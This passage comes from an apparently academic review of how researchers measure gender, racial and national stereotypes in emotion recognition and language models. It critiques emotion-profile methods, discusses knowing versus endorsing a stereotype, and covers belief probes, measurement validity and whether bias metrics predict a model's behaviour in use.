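The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek's chat model and Llama 3.3. They took 1,000 captions describing people in photographs and swapped the gender, for example changing "man" to "woman" and "he" to "she". The models then picked the person's likely emotions from a list of 26.

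Herbert and colleagues tested whether each model used each emotion label more often for one gender. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and the small model TinyLlama showed no significant difference on any emotion. GPT-4o mini and Mistral showed one each, and Llama 3.3 showed two. Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the models are significantly biased on at least one emotion, but only three of the six are. Even that overstates the evidence, because about eight of the 155 tests should come out significant by chance at the usual threshold if there is no bias. Only four did, and none of them concerned anger or sadness.

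Newer models may still have the stereotype. Small differences are harder to detect because the statistical test treats the male and female captions as unrelated, although they are copies of each other. Anger also seems to be rare in the captions. A version of Mistral that the researchers had trained further on captions about women chose it for only 20 of the 1,000. The task also differs, since the model describes somebody else in a detailed scene and can name several emotions.

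Both teams tested versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, so its results give a rough way to separate the effect of the model from that of the task. Its answers differed significantly by gender for most emotions in the role-playing task, but for only one in the caption task. This suggests that the task accounts for much of the change, though the versions were not identical. Running the 2024 prompts on current models would be a better check. Even GPT-5 mini dates from 2025, so neither experiment shows how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

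### Shame in Asia, fear in Africa

*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) applied the role-playing method to nationality, using the same survey of events with 110 countries and four models, including GPT-4o mini. The models assigned shame more often to people from the Asia-Pacific region, fear and joy to Africans, and embarrassment to Western Europeans. After "a big fight" with parents, Google's Gemma 2 assigned "anger" to an American and "sadness" to a Zambian.

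When Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked models to explain their choices, some answers contained explicit stereotypes. Given a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama 3.2 chose shame for a Chinese person, saying that failing to resolve the dispute would go against "Confucian values". For an American, it chose anxiety about where the argument might lead. The first answer attributes to the Chinese person not only an emotion but also a particular set of values that govern how they feel about a quarrel at home. The stated reason may not be what produced the model's choice, but it is still a generalization about Chinese people.

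### What an intensity score measures

Other researchers change only who a sentence is about and measure how much a program's score changes. An unbiased program should give both versions the same score. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 entries to a 2018 competition in which teams had trained programs to rate the anger, fear, joy, sadness or general positivity of tweets from 0 to 1. They generated 8,640 simple sentences from templates and compared pairs such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence about "my dad". For race, they compared average scores for names such as Ebony and Darnell with those for names such as Amanda and Adam.

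At least three quarters of the programs scored sentences about one gender consistently higher. For race, the direction was fairly uniform:

| Emotion scored | Programs higher for African American names | Programs higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |

The differences were small. Among programs with a significant bias, the average difference was at most 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, and for race it was usually nearer 0.01. The largest difference for any single pair of sentences was 0.34. A difference can be significant here because it is consistent, even if it is small. For the programs with no significant gender bias in anger, scores shifted more when the gender changed, by about 0.04 on average, but they shifted in both directions and the changes cancelled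 out.

It is less clear whose emotion the scores describe. Entrants in the competition had to infer the tweet writer's state of mind. Some templates name a person who feels something ("My daughter feels devastated"), and others name a person who causes a feeling ("This man made me feel angry"). Kiritchenko and Mohammad combine all the templates in their overall results.

This means the results can be explained in more than one way. For anger, 21 programs gave higher scores to sentences about women and 13 to sentences about men. For fear, 12 gave higher scores to sentences about women and 23 to sentences about men. Kiritchenko and Mohammad suggest that this fits the stereotypes that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. Their explanation treats anger as an emotion women feel but fear as an emotion men cause. The anger result also conflicts with the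 stereotype of angry men that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found. Comparing scores on "feels" sentences with scores on "made me feel" sentences would show whether either explanation is right.

### One score, two stories

The same problem is more serious in *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (Kadan, P. and colleagues, 2023), which trained four older language models (BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5) to sort text into anger, fear, joy or sadness, then swapped the group in otherwise identical sentences. One model labelled "Black people are very ambitious as a whole" as anger and the version about white people as joy. The models had no neutral option, so they had to assign an emotion even to a flat statement such as "Women know how to drive" (in that case, fear).

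What Kadan and colleagues call intensity is the probability the model gives to the emotion it chooses. A score of 0.9 for fear means that the model is confident in the label, not that the fear is intense. With that in mind, here is how they explain four of their results:

| Result | Explanation | Who feels the emotion |
|---|---|---|
| High anger for African Americans | The "Angry Black" stereotype | The group |
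| High fear for European Americans | White people's fear of crime and of living in mixed areas | The group |
| High fear for non-binary people | Stigma and homophobia | Other people |
| High fear for Muslims | Islamophobia | Other people |

Each explanation is believable by itself, but the model outputs only the word *fear* and a number, which don't show that white people are afraid while Muslims are feared. The researchers added that distinction from what they already knew about prejudice in society.

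If an emotion can be attributed either to a group or to people reacting to it, almost any difference between groups will match some stereotype. A match is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned that stereotype. Had the results been reversed, high fear for African Americans would have fitted the stereotype of Black men as dangerous, and high anger for European Americans could have been read as white hostility. High anger for Muslims would have matched the image of the angry fanatic.

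Kadan and colleagues note that equal scores, which would seem to count against a stereotype, may only mean that the test sentences were too weak to reveal a bias. This caution is reasonable, since the smallest of their three test sets missed differences that the others found. But they were also free to choose how to explain their results, and the two together mean that no result would clearly have counted against them.

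The results also differ across the four models. BERT and GPT-2 gave higher fear scores to sentences about Muslims than to sentences about Christians, but XLNet and T5 did the opposite. T5 gave higher fear scores to sentences about non-binary people than to sentences about men or women, whereas BERT gave them lower scores. Higher anger scores for African Americans were clear in GPT-2 and T5, mixed in XLNet, and absent in BERT. Only the higher fear scores for European Americans were fairly consistent across all four models.

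The models still treated the groups differently. For BERT, 22 of the 44 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, when chance would produce about two. The models do respond to the name of a group, but inferring a particular stereotype from that response is doubtful.

Some of the response may come from a small set of tweets. In the large texts used for pretraining, emotion words appeared with the two racial groups in nearly the same proportions. In English Wikipedia, for example, anger made up 10.4% of the emotion words found with European American terms and 10.7% of those found with African American terms. In the roughly 10,000 tweets that Kadan and colleagues used to train the models on emotion, anger made up 23% for European American terms and 52% for African American terms. Those percentages are consistent with as few as 46 sentences mentioning African Americans, so a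 few tweets could have had a large influence.

In a better test, researchers would state before running the model whose emotion they expect to find, the group's own or other people's toward it. They would then use sentences that distinguish the two, such as "Muslims are afraid" and "People are afraid of Muslims". If a model has learned Islamophobia from its training text, it should give "People are afraid of Muslims" a higher probability than "People are afraid of Christians", but it need not give "Muslims are afraid" a higher probability than "Christians are afraid". The reverse result would count against Islamophobia as the explanation.

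### When nobody names the group

A study of dialect gives firmer evidence of excess anger attributed to African Americans. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from Los Angeles and scored them for features of African American Vernacular English, such as the "be" in "They be the real troublemakers". They chose 875 tweets, about half with many of these features, and had people label the emotions in them. For the tweets rich in dialect, the reference labels came only from African Americans who speak it.

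The researchers then counted how often a program marked anger in a tweet when the reference label did not include it. For SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, this error rate was 25% on general American English and 60% on the dialect. GPT-4o mini made the error 2.8 times as often on the dialect, and also missed joy four times as often. The sample is small, with three African American annotators and only one label for about a quarter of the dialect tweets. But those annotators marked anger more often than the other annotators did, so they weren't reluctant to see it.

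This result is easier to interpret than Kadan and colleagues' because the models are clearly meant to identify the writer's emotion, and there is an answer to compare their labels with. It still doesn't show that the models associate Black people with anger. Dorn and colleagues found that the models' labels, like those of annotators from outside the community, depended more on profanity than the African American annotators' labels did. A model that treated every swear word as a sign of anger would label friendly banter in this dialect as angry, so its output would match the stereotype of the angry Black person even if it didn't associate the dialect's speakers with anger.

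Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, found a gap of this kind between men and women. They used about 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people tag each post with their own mood. The classifiers included word lists, trained programs and language models, and none of them received the writer's gender. Every type of classifier had a higher error rate for men. In 115 of 144 combinations of classifier and mood, men's posts were significantly more likely than women's to have a negative mood classified as positive or a positive mood classified as negative, and in no combination were women's posts significantly more likely to be misclassified this way.

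A chart made with these tools would show men as less emotional than they are, which is a familiar stereotype. But the programs didn't attribute anything to men, because they weren't given the writers' gender. Men may write about their feelings in ways that are harder to recognise. In a separate set of 1,001 event descriptions, human annotators who didn't know the writer's gender also misjudged men more often (27.8% of labels against 23.6%). A group difference in output is therefore not always a stereotype, even when it resembles one.

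The error can create a false difference between groups. If *e* is the share of women's emotional posts that a classifier misses, and *d* is the extra share it misses for men, then an all-female group will seem more emotional than an equally emotional all-male group by

(1 − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e* − *d*) − 1

If the classifier misses 20% of women's emotional posts and 28% of men's, its detection rate is about 11% higher for women than for men (0.80 ÷ 0.72 − 1). Smirnov and colleagues found relative differences above 10% in nearly half of the combinations they examined, and as high as 50%.

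### If the groups really differ

If women do feel sad more often than men after an argument, a model that answers "sadness" for women may have learned a fact about the world. The answer would still express a stereotype in the neutral sense, but this possibility matters to anyone who says the model is *wrong* about women. Herbert and colleagues set aside the question of accuracy by counting any gender difference in a model's answers as bias, though they admit that men and women may differ.

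Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tried to answer it with the survey their events came from, in which respondents described situations where they had felt anger, sadness, fear, joy, disgust, guilt or shame. The researchers compared these reported emotions with the answers of only one model, the middle-sized Llama 2. In the table, *recall* is the share of events people linked with an emotion to which the model gave the same label. *Precision* is the share of the model's uses of a label that matched what people had reported.

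| | Recall, men | Precision, men | Recall, women | Precision, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Sadness | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.46 |

The model missed about half of the anger in the female role and hardly any in the male role. People had linked more than half of the events it called sad for women with a different emotion. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the model reflects stereotypes rather than people's actual experience.

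The comparison shows that the model's answers about these particular events were often wrong, and wrong in a stereotypical direction. It can't show how often men and women feel each emotion, because the survey collected examples of all seven, with between 1,093 and 1,096 events for each. A woman who is sad every day and angry once a year could have given one example of each. Even a model with accurate expectations about her would then look biased toward sadness.

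Each event in the survey comes from one person, so the survey also can't show how a man and a woman would react to the *same* event, which is what the role-playing experiment is about. It records only the emotions people were willing to report, and ideas about what men and women ought to feel may have influenced those reports.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues made a similar comparison for 16 countries. The models' answers usually matched people's for joy (between 85% and 98%) and sadness (75% to 95%), but much less often for anger (33% in Sweden, 66% in Malawi) and shame (20% in Australia and the United States, 65% in Malawi). These scores are hard to interpret because they appear to measure recall, which a stereotype can raise. A model that answered "anger" for every man would score 100% on men's anger. When the researchers added gender to the prompts, agreement rose from 66% to 78% for anger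 in men from Malawi, and from 95% to 99% for sadness in women from Austria. The models may have predicted these people's emotions better, or they may just have given the stereotypical answer more often.

To find out whether a model exaggerates, researchers would have to ask large samples of men and women, or of people from different countries, about the same events and compare the spread of their answers with the model's. If 40% of women and 30% of men said an argument would make them sad, a model that answered "sadness" for every woman and "anger" for every man would turn a modest difference into an absolute one. Some of this exaggeration comes from asking for a single emotion, since a model that always gives the most likely answer can repeat it every time even if it is only slightly more likely than the next. Asking the model for percentages would remove this problem.

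Even an attribution that is accurate on average would be wrong about some individuals. The woman who reported the "serious argument with a dear person" said that she was angry, but the smallest Llama 2 model, in the role of a woman, predicted "a deep sense of sadness".

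## When an association justifies saying that a model holds a stereotype

A model that supplies words expressing disgust for a group has an emotional association with that group. Choenni and colleagues are right that this association doesn't prove the model holds a stereotype about the group, but it probably has some bearing on whether the model does.

### Weak evidence is still evidence

On a standard account, an observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. A ratio of 1,000 usually comes close to proof, while a ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis.

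Disgust would be irrelevant to a stereotype only if models produced disgusted words equally often for groups with and without that stereotype. That would be surprising, because people who write about a group's supposed vices seldom use positive language. *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (Liu, 2024) offers some direct evidence. Two annotators compared 2,976 sentences in sets of four and picked the most and least stereotypical in each set. Liu converted their choices into scores from −1 to 1 and trained three models to predict the scores. When these models scored a standard collection of film-review sentences, the more negative sentences tended to receive higher stereotype scores. But a sentence can insult a film without stereotyping anyone, so the models may have learned to treat negativity as a sign of stereotyping.

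The ratio also depends on which stereotype the hypothesis is about. A model's disgust at Romanians would hardly make it more likely that the model associates them with gymnastics. If the hypothesis is only that the model has *some* stereotype of Romanians, the disgust adds little evidence, because the hypothesis was nearly certain already. Models learn from text in which people have generalized about almost every well-known group.

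### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wonders whether a model has a stereotype of bankers as dishonest. Of 100 similar groups tested earlier, 20 were stereotyped as dishonest, so the researcher starts with a 20% probability, called the *prior*, that the model has this stereotype of bankers.

The model's emotion profile for bankers then shows strong disgust. Suppose that strong disgust appears for 60% of groups with a dishonesty stereotype and 30% of groups without one, which makes the likelihood ratio 2. Of the 100 groups, 12 have both the disgust and the stereotype, and 24 have the disgust without the stereotype. The probability that the model holds a dishonesty stereotype about bankers is therefore 12 out of 36, or 33%.

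This is an application of *conditionalization*, which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe as the standard Bayesian view of how to learn from new information. The new probability of a claim should equal its old probability given what one has learned:

P₁(*H*) = P₀(*H* | *E*)

Here *H* is the hypothesis and *E* is the evidence. The calculation is easier with odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false), because the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. A prior of 20% is odds of 0.25. A likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.5, which is again a probability of 33%.

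Suppose the researcher finds *crooked* near the top of the model's list of words for a group, and no other words related to honesty. If such a list appears for 30% of the groups the model stereotypes as dishonest and 5% of the groups it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 6.

| Evidence used | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Strong disgust | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
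| List with *crooked* | 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Both ratios multiplied (a mistake) | 12 | 3 | 75% |

The researcher calculated the disgust score from the same list of words, so once the list is known, the score is the same whether or not the model has the stereotype. The score's ratio is therefore now 1, and the probability stays at 60%. Multiplying the two original ratios would wrongly raise it to 75%.

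Reading the list can also lower the researcher's estimate. If the disgust came from *filthy* and *smelly*, and the list has no words about honesty, the estimate should fall from 33% and might well end below the original 20%. A profile is useful evidence about a list only until someone reads the list. To get beyond 60%, the researcher needs new observations, such as the model's judgements of particular bankers.

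### Knowing a stereotype and endorsing it

The example leaves open what it means for a model to "have" a stereotype. Most British people know the stereotype that the French are rude, but many think it is nonsense. In *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, Devine (1989) argues that psychologists had often overlooked this difference between knowing a stereotype and endorsing it. Devine defines a belief as a proposition that a person accepts as true, which may or may not match the stereotype they have learned.

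In Devine's first study, 40 white students listed the contents of the American stereotype of Black people, regardless of their own beliefs. They then filled in a questionnaire on racial attitudes, which Devine used to split them into more and less prejudiced halves. Every student's list included aggression or crime. The two halves wrote such similar lists that two judges could not reliably tell which half a list came from. *Lazy* appeared in 75% of the less prejudiced students' lists and 55% of the others', the opposite of what you would expect if listing a trait meant agreeing with it. With about 20 students in each half, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but there is no sign that the less prejudiced students knew the stereotype less well.

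Another 67 white students anonymously wrote down their own thoughts about Black Americans. Hostility or violence came up in 60% of the more prejudiced students' lists and 9% of the less prejudiced students'. So students who apparently knew the same stereotype differed greatly in what they said they believed.

Asking BERT to complete "Why are parents so …?" is much more like Devine's first task than the anonymous one. If many people complain about strict parents, a model that predicts their words well should rank *strict* highly, whether or not the complaint is fair. The 2021 word lists are therefore good evidence that the models had learned common stereotypes, but much weaker evidence of anything like endorsement.

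A stereotype that someone merely knows can affect their judgement. Devine showed 78 white students words for 80 milliseconds each, away from the centre of their vision, so that they could not consciously read them. For some students, 80% of the words were related to Black people or the stereotype (*jazz*, *ghetto*, *lazy*), and for others 20% were. None of the words referred to hostility. The students then read about Donald, a man of unstated race who refuses to pay his rent until his flat is repainted. Students shown more of the related words rated him as more hostile (7.52 against 6.87 on a scale from 0 to 10), while their ratings of unrelated traits hardly changed. The effect did not differ significantly between more and less prejudiced students.

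Like Devine's less prejudiced students, some chat models reject a stereotype when asked but still show the association. The stereotype may still influence a model that rejects it, but that influence alone is not enough evidence to say that the model believes the stereotype.

### What endorsement could mean for a model

Devine could ask the students what they thought, and anonymity gave them some reason to be frank. Asking a chat model is less informative, because developers train it to answer such questions in an acceptable way. But there are other signs of endorsement.

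One sign that a model holds a stereotype is that it gives the same answer to differently worded versions of a question. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) compared methods of measuring bias in models such as BERT and found that many gave conflicting results. The results depended heavily on the sentence templates, the words chosen to stand for a group or trait, and the way researchers extracted a word's representation from the model. If a model links bankers with dishonesty in one template but not in another with the same meaning, there is little reason to say that it holds a stereotype about bankers.

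Consistent answers are not enough, however, because a model that has only learned that people hold a stereotype may repeat it in any wording of "People say that bankers are …". A researcher could test this better by asking the model what people say about bankers, what bankers are really like, and how honest a particular banker is. A model that holds the stereotype should give similar answers to all three questions, while one that has only learned about it should attribute it to other people and judge the particular banker on the facts.

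The question about an individual matters most, because people use their beliefs in large part to judge new cases. The researcher could describe a person who finds a wallet and waits two days before handing it in, call the person a banker in one version and a baker in the other, and ask the model how honest the person is. If the model rates the banker as less honest across many such stories, it is using the stereotype as a premise, even if it never states the stereotype.

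A person who endorses a stereotype also tends to keep it when the facts go against it, which on Lawrence Blum's narrow definition is part of what makes it a stereotype. To test a model for this, a researcher has to work within one conversation. A standard model starts each conversation in the same state, so if it repeats the stereotype the next day, this shows only that it doesn't remember being corrected. The researcher could tell the model that the banker has returned lost wallets before, do the same for the baker, and compare how much its rating of each changes. If the baker's rating rises and the banker's hardly moves, the model is keeping the stereotype despite the evidence. If both ratings rise equally, the model may still hold a generalization about bankers, but one that it can revise for an individual.

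### Whether models have beliefs at all

All this assumes that a language model can endorse a claim. Sceptics such as Murray Shanahan have argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. Natural selection favoured reproduction rather than truth, yet people still keep track of the truth in some areas because that helps them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise keep track of which statements are true because that helps it predict text. The reply shows only that models could have beliefs.

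To help answer it, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for counting something inside a model as a belief. They should hold to a reasonable degree, not perfectly:

- *Accuracy:* on settled questions where one would expect the model to be right, the internal representation should mostly mark true statements as true.
- *Coherence:* it should respect logic and survive rephrasing. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
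- *Uniformity:* it should work in the same way across subjects, from cities to numbers to people's job performance.
- *Use:* the model should rely on it in producing its answers.

Researchers look for such representations with *probes*, small programs trained to predict from a model's internal numbers whether a statement is true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had probably detected something other than truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested whether a model uses such a representation by altering the numbers that seemed to mark a statement as true and checking whether the model's answers got worse.

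Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on any set of settled facts, "true" coincides with other properties, such as "true and believed by most Westerners". A probe trained on statements about capitals and penguins might therefore be detecting what people commonly accept rather than what is true. This hardly matters for geography, but a model can know the stereotype "Bankers are dishonest" without endorsing it, and a probe that detects common acceptance would wrongly indicate endorsement. A researcher would need to train the probe on popular myths as well, so that it distinguishes true statements from popular falsehoods.

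Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to look inside models because they doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. That doubt now looks too strong for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment would turn out. They asked 16 questions about each case, including requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets.

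If a model has a belief about whether a patient has a disease, a single probability should explain its answers to all 16 questions. Smolin and Wilder estimated that probability from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were harder to predict, reacted to irrelevant differences in wording, and often needed to be more certain before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet.

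These results concern beliefs about particular cases, not generalizations about groups, but the same method could be used to study those generalizations. A researcher could write several hundred descriptions of people, mention the person's group in half of them, and ask the same varied questions about each. If naming the group shifts the model's numerical estimates, and its ratings, decisions and bets all shift accordingly, the model can fairly be said to act on a belief about the group. If the shift appears in only one kind of question, the wording is a likelier cause. The models from 2021 would probably do badly on this test. The smallest model that Smolin and Wilder tested has 4 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the largest in Choenni and colleagues' study.

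A belief may also be a property of the conversation more than of the model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in those probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. A model could therefore treat a banker as dishonest after one piece of reasoning and not after another, so a researcher would have to repeat the whole process many times before attributing the stereotype to the model.

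Philosophers disagree about how much this kind of evidence can show about what a model believes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) says that some versions of interpretationism might imply that even thermometers have beliefs, which suggests that being predictable is not enough for having beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel requires much more. He argues that believing something includes being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a model without experiences could not believe that bankers are dishonest, no matter how it treated them. *AI Wellbeing* notes that few theories of belief require this. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still refuse to call the hidden number a belief. Such a sceptic can still say that the model acts as if it held the stereotype, which is enough for predicting what it will do.

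### Whether a test measures stereotypes

A researcher who has decided what counts as a stereotype still has to measure it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes between a *construct*, which is what one wants to know about, and its *operationalization*, the procedure meant to measure it. For example, some American health programs used the cost of patients' care to identify those who needed care most. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. As a result, only 18% of the patients chosen by one such program were Black.

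In an emotion profile, the share of words with an emotion label is the operationalization. What it measures is less clear, because Choenni and colleagues use it to study both emotions and stereotypes. A measurement should first be *reliable*, giving similar results when one repeats it. It should also be *valid*, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. As *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) puts the distinction in a study of models used as judges, random errors make a measurement unreliable and systematic errors make it invalid. Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity and stress that each is a matter of degree. Here they are applied to emotion profiles as a measure of stereotypes:

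| Aspect of validity | Question | How emotion profiles do |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Fairly well: *gross* and *rabid* do sound like prejudice |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Badly: it misses unemotional stereotypes and counts insults that name no trait |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other, well-tested measures? | Unclear |
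| Discriminant | Does it avoid measuring something else? | Badly: it also picks up general negativity and complaints invited by the question |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things outside the measure? | The 2021 experiments did not test this |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know? | Partly: disgust toward gay people matches surveys |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on it? | A developer could pass a model with a mild profile and many stereotypes |

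Agreement with other measures can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS treats arrests as a measure of crime, so its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that do the same, and the agreement would hide the mistake they share. Two emotion dictionaries could likewise agree about the word *lesbian* because their annotators had the same prejudices.

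Tests explicitly about stereotypes can have similar problems. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used collections, pair a sentence meant to express a stereotype with one meant to contradict or avoid it. A model scores worse if it usually assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and others criticized both collections. Delobelle and colleagues summarize the objection to StereoSet as ambiguities, assumptions and faulty data, and also mention quality problems in CrowS-Pairs.

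Some of the sentence pairs that Liu reproduces are flawed. In one, the stereotype is "Those suits can only be made by the Italian tailor" and the supposed opposite has a Chinese tailor instead, which generalizes about a nationality just as much. In another, the stereotypical musician is "very creative" and the anti-stereotypical one is "very lazy", although people say both about musicians. In a third, a man who drank a lot at the weekend is called Micheal in one sentence and Wong Chang in the other. Neither sentence describes a group, and a preference for one of them could have many causes. Liu also found that the "anti-stereotype" in one pair is sometimes more stereotypical than the "stereotype" in another.

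The overall score can also mislead even when the individual pairs are sound. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that StereoSet has far fewer examples for some kinds of group than for others. A model could look fairer on average while staying just as biased about religion or gender. Someone also has to decide whether a flattering generalization such as "Asians are good at math" should count against a model. It is clearly a stereotype on the neutral definition, but a team that wants to measure harm might reasonably leave it out.

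A poor score on one of these tests is therefore weaker evidence that a model holds a stereotype than the test's name suggests, though the models may still hold stereotypes.

### Measuring traits directly

A more direct method is to build a profile from traits instead of emotions. Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) did this for twelve models in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, using the warmth and competence scales of the stereotype content model. They also divided warmth into sociability and morality, and competence into ability and agency, and added scales for status, politics and religion.

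For each scale, the researchers took words for its two ends, such as *friendliness* and *unfriendly* for sociability, from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled. They ran these words through a model in sentences without names or gendered pronouns and averaged the internal representations for each end. Subtracting the low end's average from the high end's gives a direction in the model's internal space, which for sociability runs from unfriendly to friendly. They then put 100 women's names and 100 men's names into sentences such as "This is Mary" and calculated where each name fell along each direction.

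They checked the scales by testing whether other words from the dictionary fell on the correct side. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, 79% did for warmth and 81% for competence. The check is less convincing for religion because it used 142 religious words and only 6 non-religious ones. Google's Gemma model scored 96% on that scale, but it would have scored the same by placing every word on the religious side.

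In all twelve models, women's names were closer to the warm end than men's names were. Men's names were closer to the competent end in ten of them. Of the other two, GPT-Neo associated women's names with competence as well as warmth, and OLMo showed no significant difference on competence. On the narrower scales, men's names were significantly closer to ability in nine models, to agency in seven and to high status in six.

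This is better evidence of a stereotype than an emotion profile would be, because warmth and competence are traits. The results also address the objection, which applies to most negative associations, that the models may just have a more positive association with one group overall. *Warm* and *competent* are both pleasant words, so if that were the whole explanation, one gender's names should score higher on both scales. In ten models, each gender scored higher on one scale. A more positive association overall can't explain that on its own, though it could explain the result for GPT-Neo.

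Names convey more than gender, and the men's names may have scored higher on competence partly because some presidents and chief executives are called James. When Schuster and colleagues used nine words such as *mother* and *aunt* for women and nine such as *father* and *uncle* for men, the differences in competence were not significant, though such short lists make differences hard to detect. The method also shows only that a direction exists in a model's representations, not that the model uses it when judging someone, so it doesn't establish that Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use is met. Schuster and colleagues say that their profiles can't replace tests on particular tasks, and Delobelle and colleagues had earlier advised against measures based on internal representations altogether.

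### Tests that would strengthen the claim

To get from an emotion profile to a stereotype, a researcher could work through these tests, which ask progressively more of the model:

1. Check that the association belongs to the group. A trait word such as *dishonest* should have a positive typicality score for bankers, and a higher one than for other groups.
2. Check that it belongs to the trait, by comparing *dishonest* with equally unpleasant words such as *cruel*.
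3. Reword the question without changing its meaning, and include negations. An association that passes all three checks justifies saying that the model has *learned* the stereotype.
4. Ask separately what people say about bankers and what bankers are like. If the model attributes dishonesty to them only in the first case, its answers suggest knowledge without endorsement.
5. Have the model judge individuals who differ only in whether they are bankers, using ratings, decisions and bets. A consistent difference justifies saying that the model *applies* the stereotype, even if it rejected the idea when asked directly.
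6. Give the model the same favourable information about a banker and about someone else. If it revises its opinion of the banker less, the stereotype is resistant to evidence and comes closer to Blum's narrow definition.
7. Alter the internal representation that links bankers with dishonesty and repeat the judgements of individuals. If the difference between bankers and others disappears while the model's other answers stay the same, that representation was producing it.

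## Whether biases encoded in a model predict its behaviour in use

Developers usually test a language model for bias before they know everything people will use it for. If the associations encoded in the model predict its later behaviour, one test can serve many uses. Otherwise, someone has to test every hiring tool, comment filter and chatbot separately, and measurements like the emotion profiles are little guide to how those systems will treat people.

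### Why some researchers test only behaviour

Orgad and Belinkov's *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) gives the example of a program that filters CVs. If it passes a larger share of qualified men than of qualified women, it clearly harms women, who lose interviews they should have had. But if men's names lie closer than women's to words about careers inside the model, it is unclear how that affects anyone. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that about a third reported only internal measures like this one.

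Internal measures would still be useful if a better score reliably predicted fairer treatment. Many researchers had assumed it did, but Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no earlier work that confirmed this. Their paper, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), tests the assumption on hundreds of trained models.

They used word embeddings, which are simpler than language models and quick to train. To measure encoded bias, they used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which other researchers had modelled on the IAT. It starts by scoring how much closer a word *w* is to one list of words, *A*, than to another, *B*:

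s(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average cos(*w*, *a*) − average cos(*w*, *b*)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between two words' lists of numbers, and the averages run over the words *a* in *A* and *b* in *B*. If *A* contains male words and *B* female ones, a positive score means that *w* is closer to the male words. WEAT then compares two sets of such words, for example words about maths and words about the arts:

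effect size = (average s for maths − average s for arts) ÷ standard deviation of s

An effect size of zero means that maths is no more "male" than the arts.

To measure bias in use, the researchers trained programs for two tasks. The first was *coreference resolution*, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", *she* is presumably the farmer, but a program that associates nurses with women may choose the nurse. The researchers measured bias by how much better the program did when the pronoun fitted the stereotype of the job. The second task was detecting hate speech in tweets, for which they compared the program's precision and recall for tweets aimed at different groups.

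They then made each embedding more or less biased on purpose. One method removed some of the stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or some of the anti-stereotypical ones from the training text. The other moved words such as *she* and *housekeeper* closer together or further apart in a finished embedding. After each change, they measured WEAT and the task program's bias again.

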